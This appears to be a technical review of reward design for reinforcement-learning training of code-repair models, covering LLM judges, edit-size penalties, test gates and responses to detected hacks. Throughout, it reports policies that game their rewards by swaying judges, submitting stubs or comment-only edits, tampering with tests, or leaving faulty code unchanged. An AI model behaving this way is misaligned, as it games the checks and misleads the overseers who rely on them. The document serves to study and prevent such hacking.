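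Judging the same patch twice against the same rubric usually gave nearly the same score. Writing a new rubric changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average and often changed how the patches ranked. Four patches for another Django problem made the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. If those four formed a GRPO group, training would push the policy away from the fourth patch and towards the other three.

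A rubric can instead be drafted from the reference fix and then corrected by people. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, used this method on 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the original bug. The judge rejected 219 (43.5%) of them. It marked 60.6% of the rejected patches as breaking a requirement in the rubric and 26.6% as not addressing the underlying cause. Some rejections were wrong, including five that cited compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed the tests.

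Cost is unlikely to rule rubrics out. Gerek and colleagues paid about $0.25 to write a typical rubric and half a cent to judge a patch. At those prices, a training step with 32 tasks and 16 rollouts per task would cost roughly $8 for the rubrics and $2.60 for the judging. Later steps could reuse the rubrics.

### Policies that learn to please the judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy can learn to exploit them. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case from question answering rather than code repair. One policy's score rose suddenly, although its answers hadn't improved. It had learned to present wrong answers in a way that the judge tended to accept. On questions that the policy hadn't been trained on, the judge accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

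The judge in that case could see the reference answer, so access to a reference doesn't prevent this kind of hacking. Repeating the judgement didn't help either, because the judge made nearly the same mistakes each time. But the hacking appeared in only one of 16 training runs, and Su didn't see it again after switching to a judge with much shorter instructions.

A code policy could find a similar shortcut through comments or names, since Moon and colleagues showed that both can influence a judge. But the Nemotron-Cascade policy trained against a judge and still solved a larger share of problems, as measured by tests. This suggests that policies don't always find such a shortcut, or at least that it doesn't always replace real repairs.

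## Does rewarding small edits help, or does it teach the model to do too little?

A reward for passing tests blocks most trivial edits, but it does not depend on how much code the policy changes. A policy can rewrite a whole function to correct one character and still earn the full reward. Over-editing, or changing more code than the repair needs, gives reviewers more lines to read and may break something that no test covers. Some designers therefore penalize the policy for the size of its edits. If the penalty is too high, the policy under-edits, meaning it changes less code than the repair needs. In the extreme case, it returns the faulty program unchanged.

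### When doing nothing pays

The simplest charge subtracts a fixed price for every changed line:

$$R = C - \lambda s$$

C is 1 if the patched program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, s is the number of changed lines, and λ is the price per line. The original program is faulty, so leaving it unchanged earns 0. If an edit of s lines has a probability p of passing the tests, its expected reward is p − λs. Editing therefore pays only if

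$$p > \lambda s$$

A penalty of 0.05 per line takes 0.3 off the reward for a six-line edit, so the policy needs at least a 30% chance of success to gain from trying. Suppose six of eight rollouts make such an edit, only one of the six passes, and the other two rollouts change nothing.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One edit that passes | 0.7 | +2.44 |
| Five edits that fail | −0.3 | −0.61 |
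| Two unchanged programs | 0 | +0.30 |

The update strongly reinforces the successful repair, but the six attempts have an average advantage of −0.10, so on balance training moves the policy towards leaving the code unchanged.

Lowering the penalty on edit size helps only if some rollouts succeed. Suppose seven rollouts each edit six lines and fail, and the eighth changes nothing. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 however small the penalty is, because GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group. On hard tasks, even a tiny penalty can therefore teach the policy to leave the program unchanged.

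One way to weaken the incentive to do too little is to penalize only edits beyond an expected number, as BitsAI-Fix does. Another is to penalize only the rollouts that pass the tests. A failed edit then earns 0, the same as an unchanged program, and a successful edit earns more than 0 as long as the penalty stays below 1. Attempting an edit therefore has a higher expected reward than leaving the program unchanged, however small the chance of success.

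### How much do models over-edit?

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing on 400 short Python functions. They took working functions and introduced one or two small errors, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. Half of the repairs require changing a single token.

Their main measure is the share of tokens that a model's repair changes, minus the share that the smallest repair changes. They count insertions, deletions and replacements, and include only repairs that pass the tests. A score of 0 means the repair changes no more than necessary. They tested each model with a plain request to fix the function, then again with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. The table shows results for three models without extended reasoning, and the average over all 50 combinations of model and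 reasoning setting.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess edit | Passed, added instruction | Excess edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| Average | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

A model can have a good repair rate and still make large edits. In one case, a function needed a correction to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and a new way of resampling a curve. Among the 530 passing repairs with the most excess editing, 64% added general checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task in a new way instead of correcting the existing code.

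The added instruction reduced excess editing in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. Models can therefore make smaller edits and still repair as many bugs, at least when the bug is small and local.

A large edit can be a valid repair. A reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with high excess and could reach a verdict on 96. Of those, about 82% contained unnecessary changes, and the other 18% were valid alternative repairs. A penalty on edit size would lower the reward for these valid repairs too, even though it doesn't compare their wording with the reference fix.

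### Charging only for repairs that work

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *QiMeng-PRepair* that reinforcement learning can make over-editing worse. They trained models to repair code in Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and rewarded them only for correctness. They measured edit cost as the smallest number of lines to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the faulty program. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but their edit cost rose above 0.6.

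Their method, PRepair, adds a small charge. Let zᵢ be the number of standard deviations by which a passing rollout's edit cost differs from the average of the passing rollouts in its group. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta\,\sigma(z_i) & \text{if the rollout passes and at least a share } \alpha \text{ of its group passes} \\ 1 & \text{if the rollout passes but a smaller share of its group does} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout fails} \end{cases}$$

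The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β limits the size of the penalty. With β at 0.05, every passing repair receives a reward above 0.95, while an unchanged faulty program receives 0.

The penalty is small, but it matters when every rollout passes. Suppose four of eight passing rollouts have an edit cost of 0.1 and the other four have 0.5. Their rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Without the penalty, all eight advantages would be zero. The threshold α, which is 0.8 in the main Python run, turns the penalty off on tasks the policy still often fails.

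To measure success, Ke and colleagues introduce fixₚ@k. A repair qualifies if it passes the tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference fix. If c of n sampled repairs qualify, the score is

$$\text{fix}_p@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts qualifies. For a single attempt, the estimate is c/n. The different correct fix for `mean_known` easily qualifies at p = 1, because it replaces one line while the reference fix inserts two. It doesn't matter that the two fixes share no new lines.

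The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Small repairs" (fix₁@1) is the share of attempts that pass with an edit no larger than the reference fix.

| Reward | Python: passed | Python: small repairs | Verilog: passed | Verilog: small repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

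On Verilog, the model rewarded for correctness alone repaired more programs than the untrained one, but only about one in eight of its successful repairs was as small as the reference fix. With PRepair, nearly all successful repairs were that small. This result probably overstates the method's benefit, because language models created both the training and the test bugs by altering working code from the same collection. The improvement is still large on Python, where people wrote the test bugs.

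Prompting the model to make minimal changes was less reliable. On Verilog, it raised GPT-4's share of small repairs from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%.

PRepair's penalty also seems to reduce correctness. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with it passed 79.1% of Python attempts, against 80.5% with the correctness-only reward. Given ten attempts per problem, it solved 81.1%, down from 86.5% before training. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the larger model's pass rate on Python from 91.2% to 88.8%. The threshold seems to matter less, since applying the smaller penalty to every group gave a pass rate of 90.7% and almost the same share of small repairs.

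Zhu and colleagues also trained models, using a reward with a different scale. A failed repair, including an unchanged faulty program, receives −0.2, and a passing repair receives 0.1 minus its excess edit. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore receives less than a failed one, so a policy that can only succeed with a rewrite that large gets a higher expected reward by leaving the bug in place. This is true for any nonzero probability of success p, because attempting a repair with excess e changes the expected reward by p(0.3 − e), which is negative here.

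Rewarding small edits doesn't seem to have harmed the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows results on kinds of error absent from its training data, and the change in its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, which here was the smaller repair.

| Training | Passed | Excess edit | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
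| Supervised fine-tuning on the smallest repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| DPO | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, with edit charge | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning produced very small edits, but the model failed on more than half of the unfamiliar errors. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for larger edits made edits much smaller without lowering the pass rate. The preference for small edits also carried over to real Java bugs, where a 14-billion-parameter model changed an average of 34.5 tokens per repair, down from 40.3 before training. Its pass rate barely changed, from 14.9% to 14.5%.

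### Checking which changes were needed

Edit size is a poor guide to whether a repair works. In Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was only about 0.13 among repairs of the same program. Their method therefore runs tests to find out which changed lines contribute to the repair:

1. The program matches each part of the policy's patch to a part of the reference fix.
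2. It puts the policy's version into the reference fix, in place of the matching part, and runs the tests.
3. If the tests pass, the policy gets credit for repairing that fault, and the program finds the smallest part of the policy's change that still works.

Precision is the share of the policy's changed lines that were needed, counting at most a few more lines per fault than the reference fix uses. Recall is the share of faults repaired, and it is set to 1 if the whole program passes. The reward combines the test result T, which is 0 or 1, with the two measures:

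$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}T + \tfrac{1}{3}F_1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A faulty program returned unchanged scores 0 because nothing was repaired. A patch that repairs one of two faults scores above 0 even though it fails the tests. The training program scales T and F₁ separately within each group to keep F₁ from outweighing correctness. With the chosen weights and groups of six, a passing rollout always gets a higher advantage than a failing one.

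For `mean_known`, the different correct fix would earn the full reward if the method matched it to the reference's two new lines, because it works in their place and contains nothing unnecessary. But the method still depends on the reference fix for location. Under the published formula, a correct repair elsewhere in the program, with no part matching the reference, would have a precision of 0 and earn only two thirds of the full reward.

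Zhan and colleagues trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 5,274 programs with single-line bugs. They also gave the models 1,512 correct programs and falsely stated in the prompt that the code had bugs. Each cell shows the results for the three models, from smallest to largest.

| Reward | Tests passed | Lines changed | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.5 / 41.2 / 72.9% | 15.3 / 13.7 / 7.4 | 30.6 / 36.6 / 31.1% |
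| Tests only | 55.1 / 63.9 / 76.3% | 13.8 / 11.9 / 7.9 | 19.3 / 30.7 / 26.9% |
| PRepair's reward | 53.3 / 59.3 / 77.3% | 3.7 / 3.5 / 2.7 | 43.3 / 47.0 / 44.4% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3 / 62.5 / 79.3% | 3.0 / 3.0 / 2.6 | 48.0 / 51.6 / 45.8% |

PRepair's reward accounts for most of the reduction in edit size. Compared with the tests-only reward, it lowered the pass rates of the two smaller models but not that of the largest. PreciseCoder's pass rates are 2 to 3 points higher than those with PRepair's reward, a modest advantage given that PreciseCoder's results at 9 billion parameters varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

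The last column covers programs that were already correct. The tests-only reward made models more likely to alter them, and PreciseCoder made models less likely to, although its training included no correct programs. When the team added 1,055 correct programs to the tests-only training and directly rewarded the model for leaving them alone, the 4-billion-parameter model left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged. But its pass rate on faulty programs was lower, at 50.6% compared with 55.1% without the extra programs.

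PreciseCoder's smaller edits also didn't prevent larger repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 32.7% of the problems with PreciseCoder's reward, compared with 28.1% when rewarded only for passing tests and 27.1% with PRepair's reward. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the reference fixes with PreciseCoder's reward, 58% more with the tests-only reward, and 37% more with PRepair's. Computing PreciseCoder's reward added 5–7% to the training time.

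### Learning the size of an edit from human fixes

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, leave edit size out of the reward. They train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human fixes from the policy's. It sees the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair, and estimates the probability D that a person wrote the repair. The reward is

$$R = T \times D$$

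An unchanged faulty program fails the tests and earns 0, even if the discriminator mistakes it for human work.

The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes. Suppose 80% of human fixes change only one or two lines, but only 20% of the policy's correct fixes do. An ideal discriminator that uses only edit size would give these small fixes a D of 0.8 and larger ones 0.2. Once the policy makes small fixes as often as people do, both values become 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favours smaller edits. A fixed penalty per changed line would continue to favour them.

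The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 repairs of programs from coding contests. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were about as large as human ones. Rewarding only passed tests gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to. With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the edits stayed small but accuracy didn't improve, since the policy could make edits that looked human without learning to repair the bug.

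This approach needs many human fixes. Damani and colleagues also warn that training two models against each other can be unstable, and they had to work to control the instability.

### A reward that pays for unchanged code

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, studied what happens when one model edits code written by another. The tasks are changes requested in pull requests for projects in the programming language Rust, and include new features as well as repairs. The reward multiplies a score for edit size by a score for running the code:

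$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\frac{D_m}{D_h}} \times (0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}})$$

Here b is 1 if the code builds, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass after the edit, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. The size of an edit is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). D_m is the size of the policy's edit, and D_h is the size of the developer's.

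Multiplying the two scores can still reward the model for doing nothing, because an unchanged program can earn 0.6 for building and passing the old tests. The table shows the rewards for a case where the developer changed 100 characters on three lines.

| Output | Size score | Running score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit of the developer's size | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Unchanged program that builds | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
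| Correct edit with twice as many characters and lines | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Edit of the developer's size that passes only the old tests | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Edit that doesn't build | any | 0 | 0 |

An unchanged program gets a higher reward than a correct edit twice the size of the developer's. Even when the edit would be the same size as the developer's, attempting it raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above about 50% when failed edits still pass the old tests, or about 80% when failed edits don't build. Before training, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, passed all the tests on only 12% to 24% of the tasks, depending on which model had written the code.

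After training, the model returned the code unchanged on 19.94% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the size score, which they say makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't work out how to make the edit. They don't report the rate for the untrained model, so it's unclear how training affected it. In the evaluation, the unchanged programs built only 19% to 37% of the time, probably because the rest of the pull request had altered the code around them. If the training tasks were similar, leaving the code unchanged often earned 0 in training too.

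The reward reduced over-editing. On code written by a Qwen model, the average edit fell from 413 characters to 233, and the share of tasks that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the average fell only from 93 characters to 74, so part of the larger reduction comes from tasks it failed before or after training. A stricter prompt didn't consistently make this model's edits smaller.

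One task was to make a function called `endianness` handle a new type of processor. The untrained model also added an unrequested definition with a syntax error that broke the build. The trained model added only the missing case.

The trained model did worse when a small change had to be made throughout the code. In `cooked_byte_string`, the task was to replace the name `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did this, but the trained model kept the old return type and made an unrelated change to which characters the function skips. If the old name no longer existed elsewhere in the project, this output wouldn't build and would get no reward, so the trained model may have carried over a habit of leaving code alone from tasks where that was rewarded.

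## How can signals be combined so that trivial edits earn nothing?

Similarity, tool signals, judges and weak tests can each reward some kind of trivial edit when used alone. Designers therefore combine signals, usually in one of three ways. A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. A gate withholds the reward from any patch that fails a check. A layered reward has fixed steps, such as 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.5 for code that only compiles and 1 for a real repair.

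### Why adding signals isn't enough

Adding a bonus for compiling to a similarity score doesn't change the advantages for `mean_known`, because all five rollouts compile and get the same bonus.

Tests are more useful because the rollouts get different results on them. Suppose one test calls the function on `[None, None]` and expects 0. The faulty code fails this test. The existing tests, which already pass, expect 3 for `[2, None, 4]` and 7 for `[7, None]`. The table shows the advantages under four rewards. In the second column, a rollout earns one point for passing the `[None, None]` test and one for passing all the existing tests.

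| Rollout | Similarity plus compile bonus | Sum of test points | Gate on the failing test | Gate on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | +0.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.5 |
| Comment | +0.46 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.5 |
| Stub | −1.98 | 0 | +1.22 | −0.5 |
| Different correct fix | +0.23 | +1.58 | +1.22 | +2.0 |
| Wrong near-copy | +0.67 | −1.58 | −0.82 | −0.5 |

The sum ranks the correct fix first, but it has the same weakness as the rubric for `mean_known`. Each of the three trivial edits earns one of the two points, so it scores at the group's average, or above average if the group doesn't contain the correct fix.

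Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO also loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. With two rollouts and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 2 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, although a total of 2 means that the rollout met both criteria. Their method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. This preserves more of the differences, but trivial edits can still earn positive advantages. In the group without the correct fix, it would give +0.73 to the stub and +0.42 to both the unchanged code and the comment, before a final rescaling across all tasks.

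A larger weight on the harder reward may not help either. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. Their remedy is to pay the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold t:

$$r'_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

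They tested this on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping within a length limit. Models trained with the condition did better on the prioritized reward than models trained with only a larger weight on it. In code repair, the reward for compiling is usually easier to earn than the reward for repairing the fault.

### Gates that protect existing behaviour

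Requiring only that the failing test pass doesn't separate the stub from the correct fix, since neither crashes on `[None, None]`. If the existing tests must pass too, only the correct fix earns a reward. Unchanged code and comment-only edits can't make the failing test pass, and stubs and deletions usually break something that worked.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* uses this kind of gate in its first round of repair training. The prompt contains the failing test but not the set of tests that guards existing behaviour. A narrow patch can still pass the gate. For example, a patch that only adds `if values == [None, None]: return 0` at the top of `mean_known` passes every test in the example but still crashes on a list of three `None` entries.

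The framework's second round makes such patches less profitable. A model reads the repaired program and writes a new test to expose any bug that remains. The policy sees this test only as a hint, because its expected answer may be wrong. The reward depends on hidden tests:

$$R_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any previously passing test now fails} \\ \min(1,\ 0.1\,\Delta) + A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

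Here Δ is the number of hidden tests that the old version failed and the new one passes, and A is 1 if the new version passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. A repair that makes three failing hidden tests pass and breaks none earns 0.3, plus 1 if no failures remain. Returning a faulty program unchanged earns 0. If the program already passes every hidden test, returning it unchanged earns 1, which is right because it needed no repair.

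Giving partial credit only for improvement over the starting program is safer than giving a compile bonus. Unchanged code and comment-only edits get no credit, and most stubs lose any credit because they fail the regression check.

### What partial credit costs

Suppose a group contains four trivial edits that compile and one attempt at a real repair that has a syntax error. A layered reward gives the trivial edits 0.5 each and the attempt 0, so their advantages are +0.5 and −2. Training then reinforces the trivial edits and pushes the policy strongly away from the only attempt at a repair. A strict gate, which gives 1 for a real repair and 0 for everything else, gives all five rollouts 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

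The same thing can happen when the group does contain a real repair. If a is the share of rollouts that repair the fault and c is the share that don't compile, the average layered reward is

$$0.5 + \frac{a - c}{2}$$

A patch that only compiles scores above this average whenever c is larger than a. In a group with one real repair, two patches that only compile and two that fail to compile, the advantages are +1.60 for the repair, +0.27 for each patch that only compiles and −1.07 for each that fails, so training mildly reinforces the patches that only compile. In the `mean_known` group every rollout compiles, so a layered reward gives the same advantages as the strict gate.

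Under a strict gate, hard tasks often produce no signal. A policy that repairs a fault in 5% of its attempts has about a 34% chance of producing at least one real repair in a group of eight. At 1%, the chance is about 8%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training small models, describes both the benefit and the drawback of such a gate in a search agent. Giving the secondary rewards only for correct answers stopped the agent from hacking them, but the policy has almost nothing to learn from when almost no answers pass the gate.

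Using easier tasks is one way to keep the gate strict and still have a signal, and it may also make hacking less likely. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems, giving 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing all the tests, and deliberately left the tests open to tampering. Both models wrote real solutions for a while, then turned to cheating when those solutions rarely earned the reward. On easier problems, one of the two kept writing real solutions. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, and the lower the limit, the sooner the cheating returned.

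*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar effect with another small model. Without countermeasures, all ten training runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on easier problems.

### Layered rewards at Tencent

Li and colleagues at Tencent tested a layered reward on real build failures. They collected 12,618 failed C and C++ builds from the company's build system and kept 1,510, using 1,110 for training and 400 for evaluation. A typical project had about 1,300 source files, but a typical repair changed three lines in one file. The projects had no tests that the team could run during training, so the reward had to rely on the compiler and a judge.

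The judge compares each patch with the developer's fix. Because such fixes often contain unrelated changes, the team trimmed them first. A language model read the compiler's error and the developer's change, and picked the lines needed to fix the error. It could drop lines but couldn't add or rewrite any. The team then compiled the project with the shorter fix. If that failed, the model tried a more cautious cut, and if that also failed, the team kept the developer's full change. They also discarded fixes that only deleted lines, because most of these were tidying up.

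A patch earns 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles, and 1 if it also does the same thing as the trimmed fix, as judged by Kimi-K2.5. A deletion that compiles therefore earns 0.5, whereas Sun and colleagues' reward gives it 0.

The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could read and edit files, run commands and compile code. It generated 8 rollouts per task. In the table, a repair counts as correct if it compiles and the judge accepts it.

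| Reward | Correct repairs | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5% | not given |
| Binary (1 for a correct repair, otherwise 0) | 47.5% | 84.25% |
| Layered (0, 0.5 or 1) | 48.0% | 86.25% |
| Layered, with step scores | 53.0% | 89.75% |

In the fourth run, which rewarded compiling alone, the early rise in compilation didn't last and correct repairs didn't increase. The team attributes this to the policy learning shortcuts such as stubs and commented-out code. The curves are consistent with that explanation but don't show how common each shortcut was.

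The repair rates with the layered and binary rewards differ by 0.5 percentage points, or two repairs out of 400, which is too small a gap to show that either reward works better. Edit commands succeeded more often with the layered reward (81.1%) than with the binary one (71.7%), but each figure comes from a single training run. Both runs also continued from a model that had already trained for 239 steps with the layered reward, so the comparison leaves out the start of training, when real repairs are rarest and partial credit should help most.

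Step scores made a clearer difference. The same judge model rates each step of a rollout, such as opening a file or making an edit, from 0 to 1. The ratings change how strongly the update acts on the text of each step, but they don't enter the reward. In a rollout with a positive advantage, a step's weight is its rating divided by the rollout's average rating, so the update reinforces a useful edit more than another look at the same file. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the update penalizes poorly rated steps more. Because the ratings don't change how rollouts rank against one another, a policy can't use impressive-looking steps to make a trivial edit outrank a real repair.

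With step scores, the policy correctly repaired 20 more of the 400 problems than it did without them, and it needed an average of 17.0 steps instead of 23.5. It solved 36 problems that the version without step scores missed, and missed 16 that the other version solved. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance from the choice of problems (p ≈ 0.006). Each version was trained only once, so luck in training is harder to rule out.

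People also checked the judge on 400 patches that compiled, half of which it had accepted. They agreed with it on 360 and found that it had wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 16. Eleven of the wrong acceptances only suppressed the compiler's message, so the judge let some trivial edits earn the full reward. Ten of the wrong rejections were equivalent repairs in a different place or form. The judge was about equally accurate on the patches of all four trained models. When the team corrected for its errors, the gain from step scores rose from 5.0 to 6.2 points.

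Over all of training, correct repairs rose from 38.5% to 53.5%, or from 154 to 214 of the 400. (The table's 53.0% comes from the matched comparison and differs by only two repairs.) This substantial rise of 60 repairs came from the full system, which also has rules for rollouts that fail for reasons outside the policy's control. When a build times out, for example, the training program ignores that rollout's text but still counts its reward as 0 in the group's average. Timeouts therefore act like extra patches that don't compile, and can give a patch that only compiles an above-average reward.

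### A judge that can only take the reward away

When tests exist, the judge can have a smaller role. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. On software tasks, each patch is tested in a separate environment from the one where the policy worked. If the patch passes, a judge examines it together with the test code and sets the reward to 0 if it classifies the pass as reward hacking. The judge can't grant a reward, so adding a comment that sways it earns nothing unless the patch also passes the tests.

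Most of the patches that reach such a judge are good, so it can remove more good patches than wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 patches pass and 69 of them are wrong, roughly the rate in Rajan's audit. A judge with the error rates that Li measured for GPT-6 Sol would remove about 41 wrong patches and 207 good ones. A judge that looks only for clear signs of hacking, as Reflection's does, should remove fewer good patches than one that decides whether each repair is correct. Reflection's account of its software tasks doesn't include a measurement of how much the judge helps.

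Reflection also tries to remove weak tasks before training begins. A model reads each task and its tests and judges whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. It does this three times, and a single negative verdict discards the task. Another judge works out the requirements from the task description, then tries to write faulty solutions that the tests accept. A separate judge looks for tests that reject reasonable solutions.

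For command-line tasks, Reflection adds a simpler check. A script that does nothing must receive a reward of 0 in each of five attempts, and the reference solution must receive a reward of 1 in each of five.

### Penalising, dropping or repairing

If a detector flags a passing patch as a hack, the training program can penalise that rollout, drop it from training, or repair the check that let it pass. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, one with a real repair and the other with a trivial edit. Both start with an advantage of +1.73. If the detector correctly flags the trivial edit, the responses have these effects:

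- Setting its reward to 0 lowers its advantage to −0.38 and raises the real repair's to +2.65.
- Dropping it leaves seven rollouts. The real repair gets +2.45, and the trivial edit has no effect on the policy.
- Repairing the check changes nothing in this step, but the trivial edit earns 0 the next time the policy tries it.

Wu and Tang stress that a penalty has to come before GRPO normalises the rewards. Halving the trivial edit's advantage afterwards would still leave it at +0.87, so training would still reinforce the edit.

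The three responses differ more when the detector is wrong. Suppose it flags the only real repair in a group of eight rollouts. Penalizing that rollout leaves all eight with a reward of 0, and dropping it leaves seven with a reward of 0, so in both cases the policy learns nothing from the repair. Repairing the check doesn't change the reward for that step, so the policy can still learn from it.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared these responses using the same detector, which relies mainly on what the code does when it runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 160 steps on 256 small software projects whose checks had known weaknesses. Most of these let the model read or alter the tests, so the hacks were more elaborate than trivial edits. The last column shows the share of 120 other tasks for which at least one of eight attempts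 was truly correct.

| Response to a flagged rollout | Hacks during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.67% |
| Penalise the rollout | 0.14% | 38.33% |
| Drop the rollout | 0.23% | 40.00% |
| Drop the whole task | 44.62% | 21.67% |
| Repair the task's check | 0.30% | 44.17% |
| Repair it and copy the repair to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.67% |

Training with no response to hacking left the model slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, when it solved 24.17% of the new tasks. Every response except dropping whole tasks almost eliminated hacking. The differences among those that worked are smaller. The model solved 56 of 120 tasks with copying repairs to similar tasks, compared with 48 with dropping rollouts and 46 with penalising. Copying's lead over each is statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.01), but the tests cover variation between tasks,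 not between training runs.

The penalty was applied to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, because the detector also flagged correct but slow programs. Dropping rollouts left 18.2% of groups without any signal, mainly on hard tasks where most passing attempts were hacks.

Dropping whole tasks did worst because a single flag removes a task. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 16 valid solutions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. By step 55, the program had dropped 251 of the 256 tasks, leaving only five for training.

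Lu and colleagues repair a check by asking a larger model to propose a change to it. A program accepts the change only if the task description and the scored tests stay intact, the flagged patch now fails, and known correct solutions still pass. The program rejected all 448 repair attempts triggered by false alarms, because a change that makes one correct solution fail normally makes the others fail too. With copying, 11 direct repairs were enough to secure all 256 projects, which took about half an hour on one GPU.

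Their experiment on 32 tasks with only two or three tests each is closer to the problem of trivial edits. In one task, the correct answer to both example inputs was 1, and the policy learned to return 1 for every input of the same form, as a stub would. To find such cases, the program ran different passing patches on new inputs and flagged the task if their outputs differed. It then added tests, with expected answers taken from a reference solution. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

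Penalties can also fail when the detector is weaker. Wong and colleagues found that most of their runs on hard coding problems ended in reward hacking despite penalties from ordinary monitors.

### An order of checks

The evidence supports running the checks in the order below. A patch that fails any of checks 1 to 5 earns 0, and a patch that passes all five earns 1. Similarity can then break ties.

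| Check | Why it belongs here | Correct repairs it may reject or mark down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patch parses and applies | It costs almost nothing, and no later check can run without it | The right change with a misquoted line of the original code |
| 2. The code really changes | Comparing the code without comments and spacing stops unchanged code and comments before the expensive checks | A change to a comment that a tool reads, such as a justified suppression of a false alarm |
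| 3. The tools accept it | Code that doesn't build can't run its tests | A repair that sets off a false warning, or whose build times out |
| 4. The failing test passes and no passing test breaks | The failing test stops edits that leave the fault in place, and the existing tests stop most stubs and deletions | A repair that differs in a detail the bug report leaves open, or that rightly changes behaviour an old test expects |
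| 5. A judge finds no hack | A judge is expensive and comments can sway it, so it sees only patches that pass the tests and can only veto them | A repair in an unusual place or form |
| 6. Similarity to the reference fix | It affects only patches that have already passed everything else | A repair worded differently from the developer's |

All failures should earn the same reward. If a malformed patch earned −1 and an unchanged program earned 0, as in Nemotron-Cascade's reward, then in a group of four unchanged programs and one malformed patch, each unchanged program would get a normalized advantage of +0.5.

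Wrong rejections also accumulate when a repair must pass several checks. If each of the five checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct repairs, independently of the others, only 77% get through, and the rest receive the same reward as edits that only change comments. This is a reason to drop a check that catches little. For example, check 2 mostly saves time if the failing test is reliable. It matters more if that test sometimes passes by chance, because unchanged code could then earn a reward.

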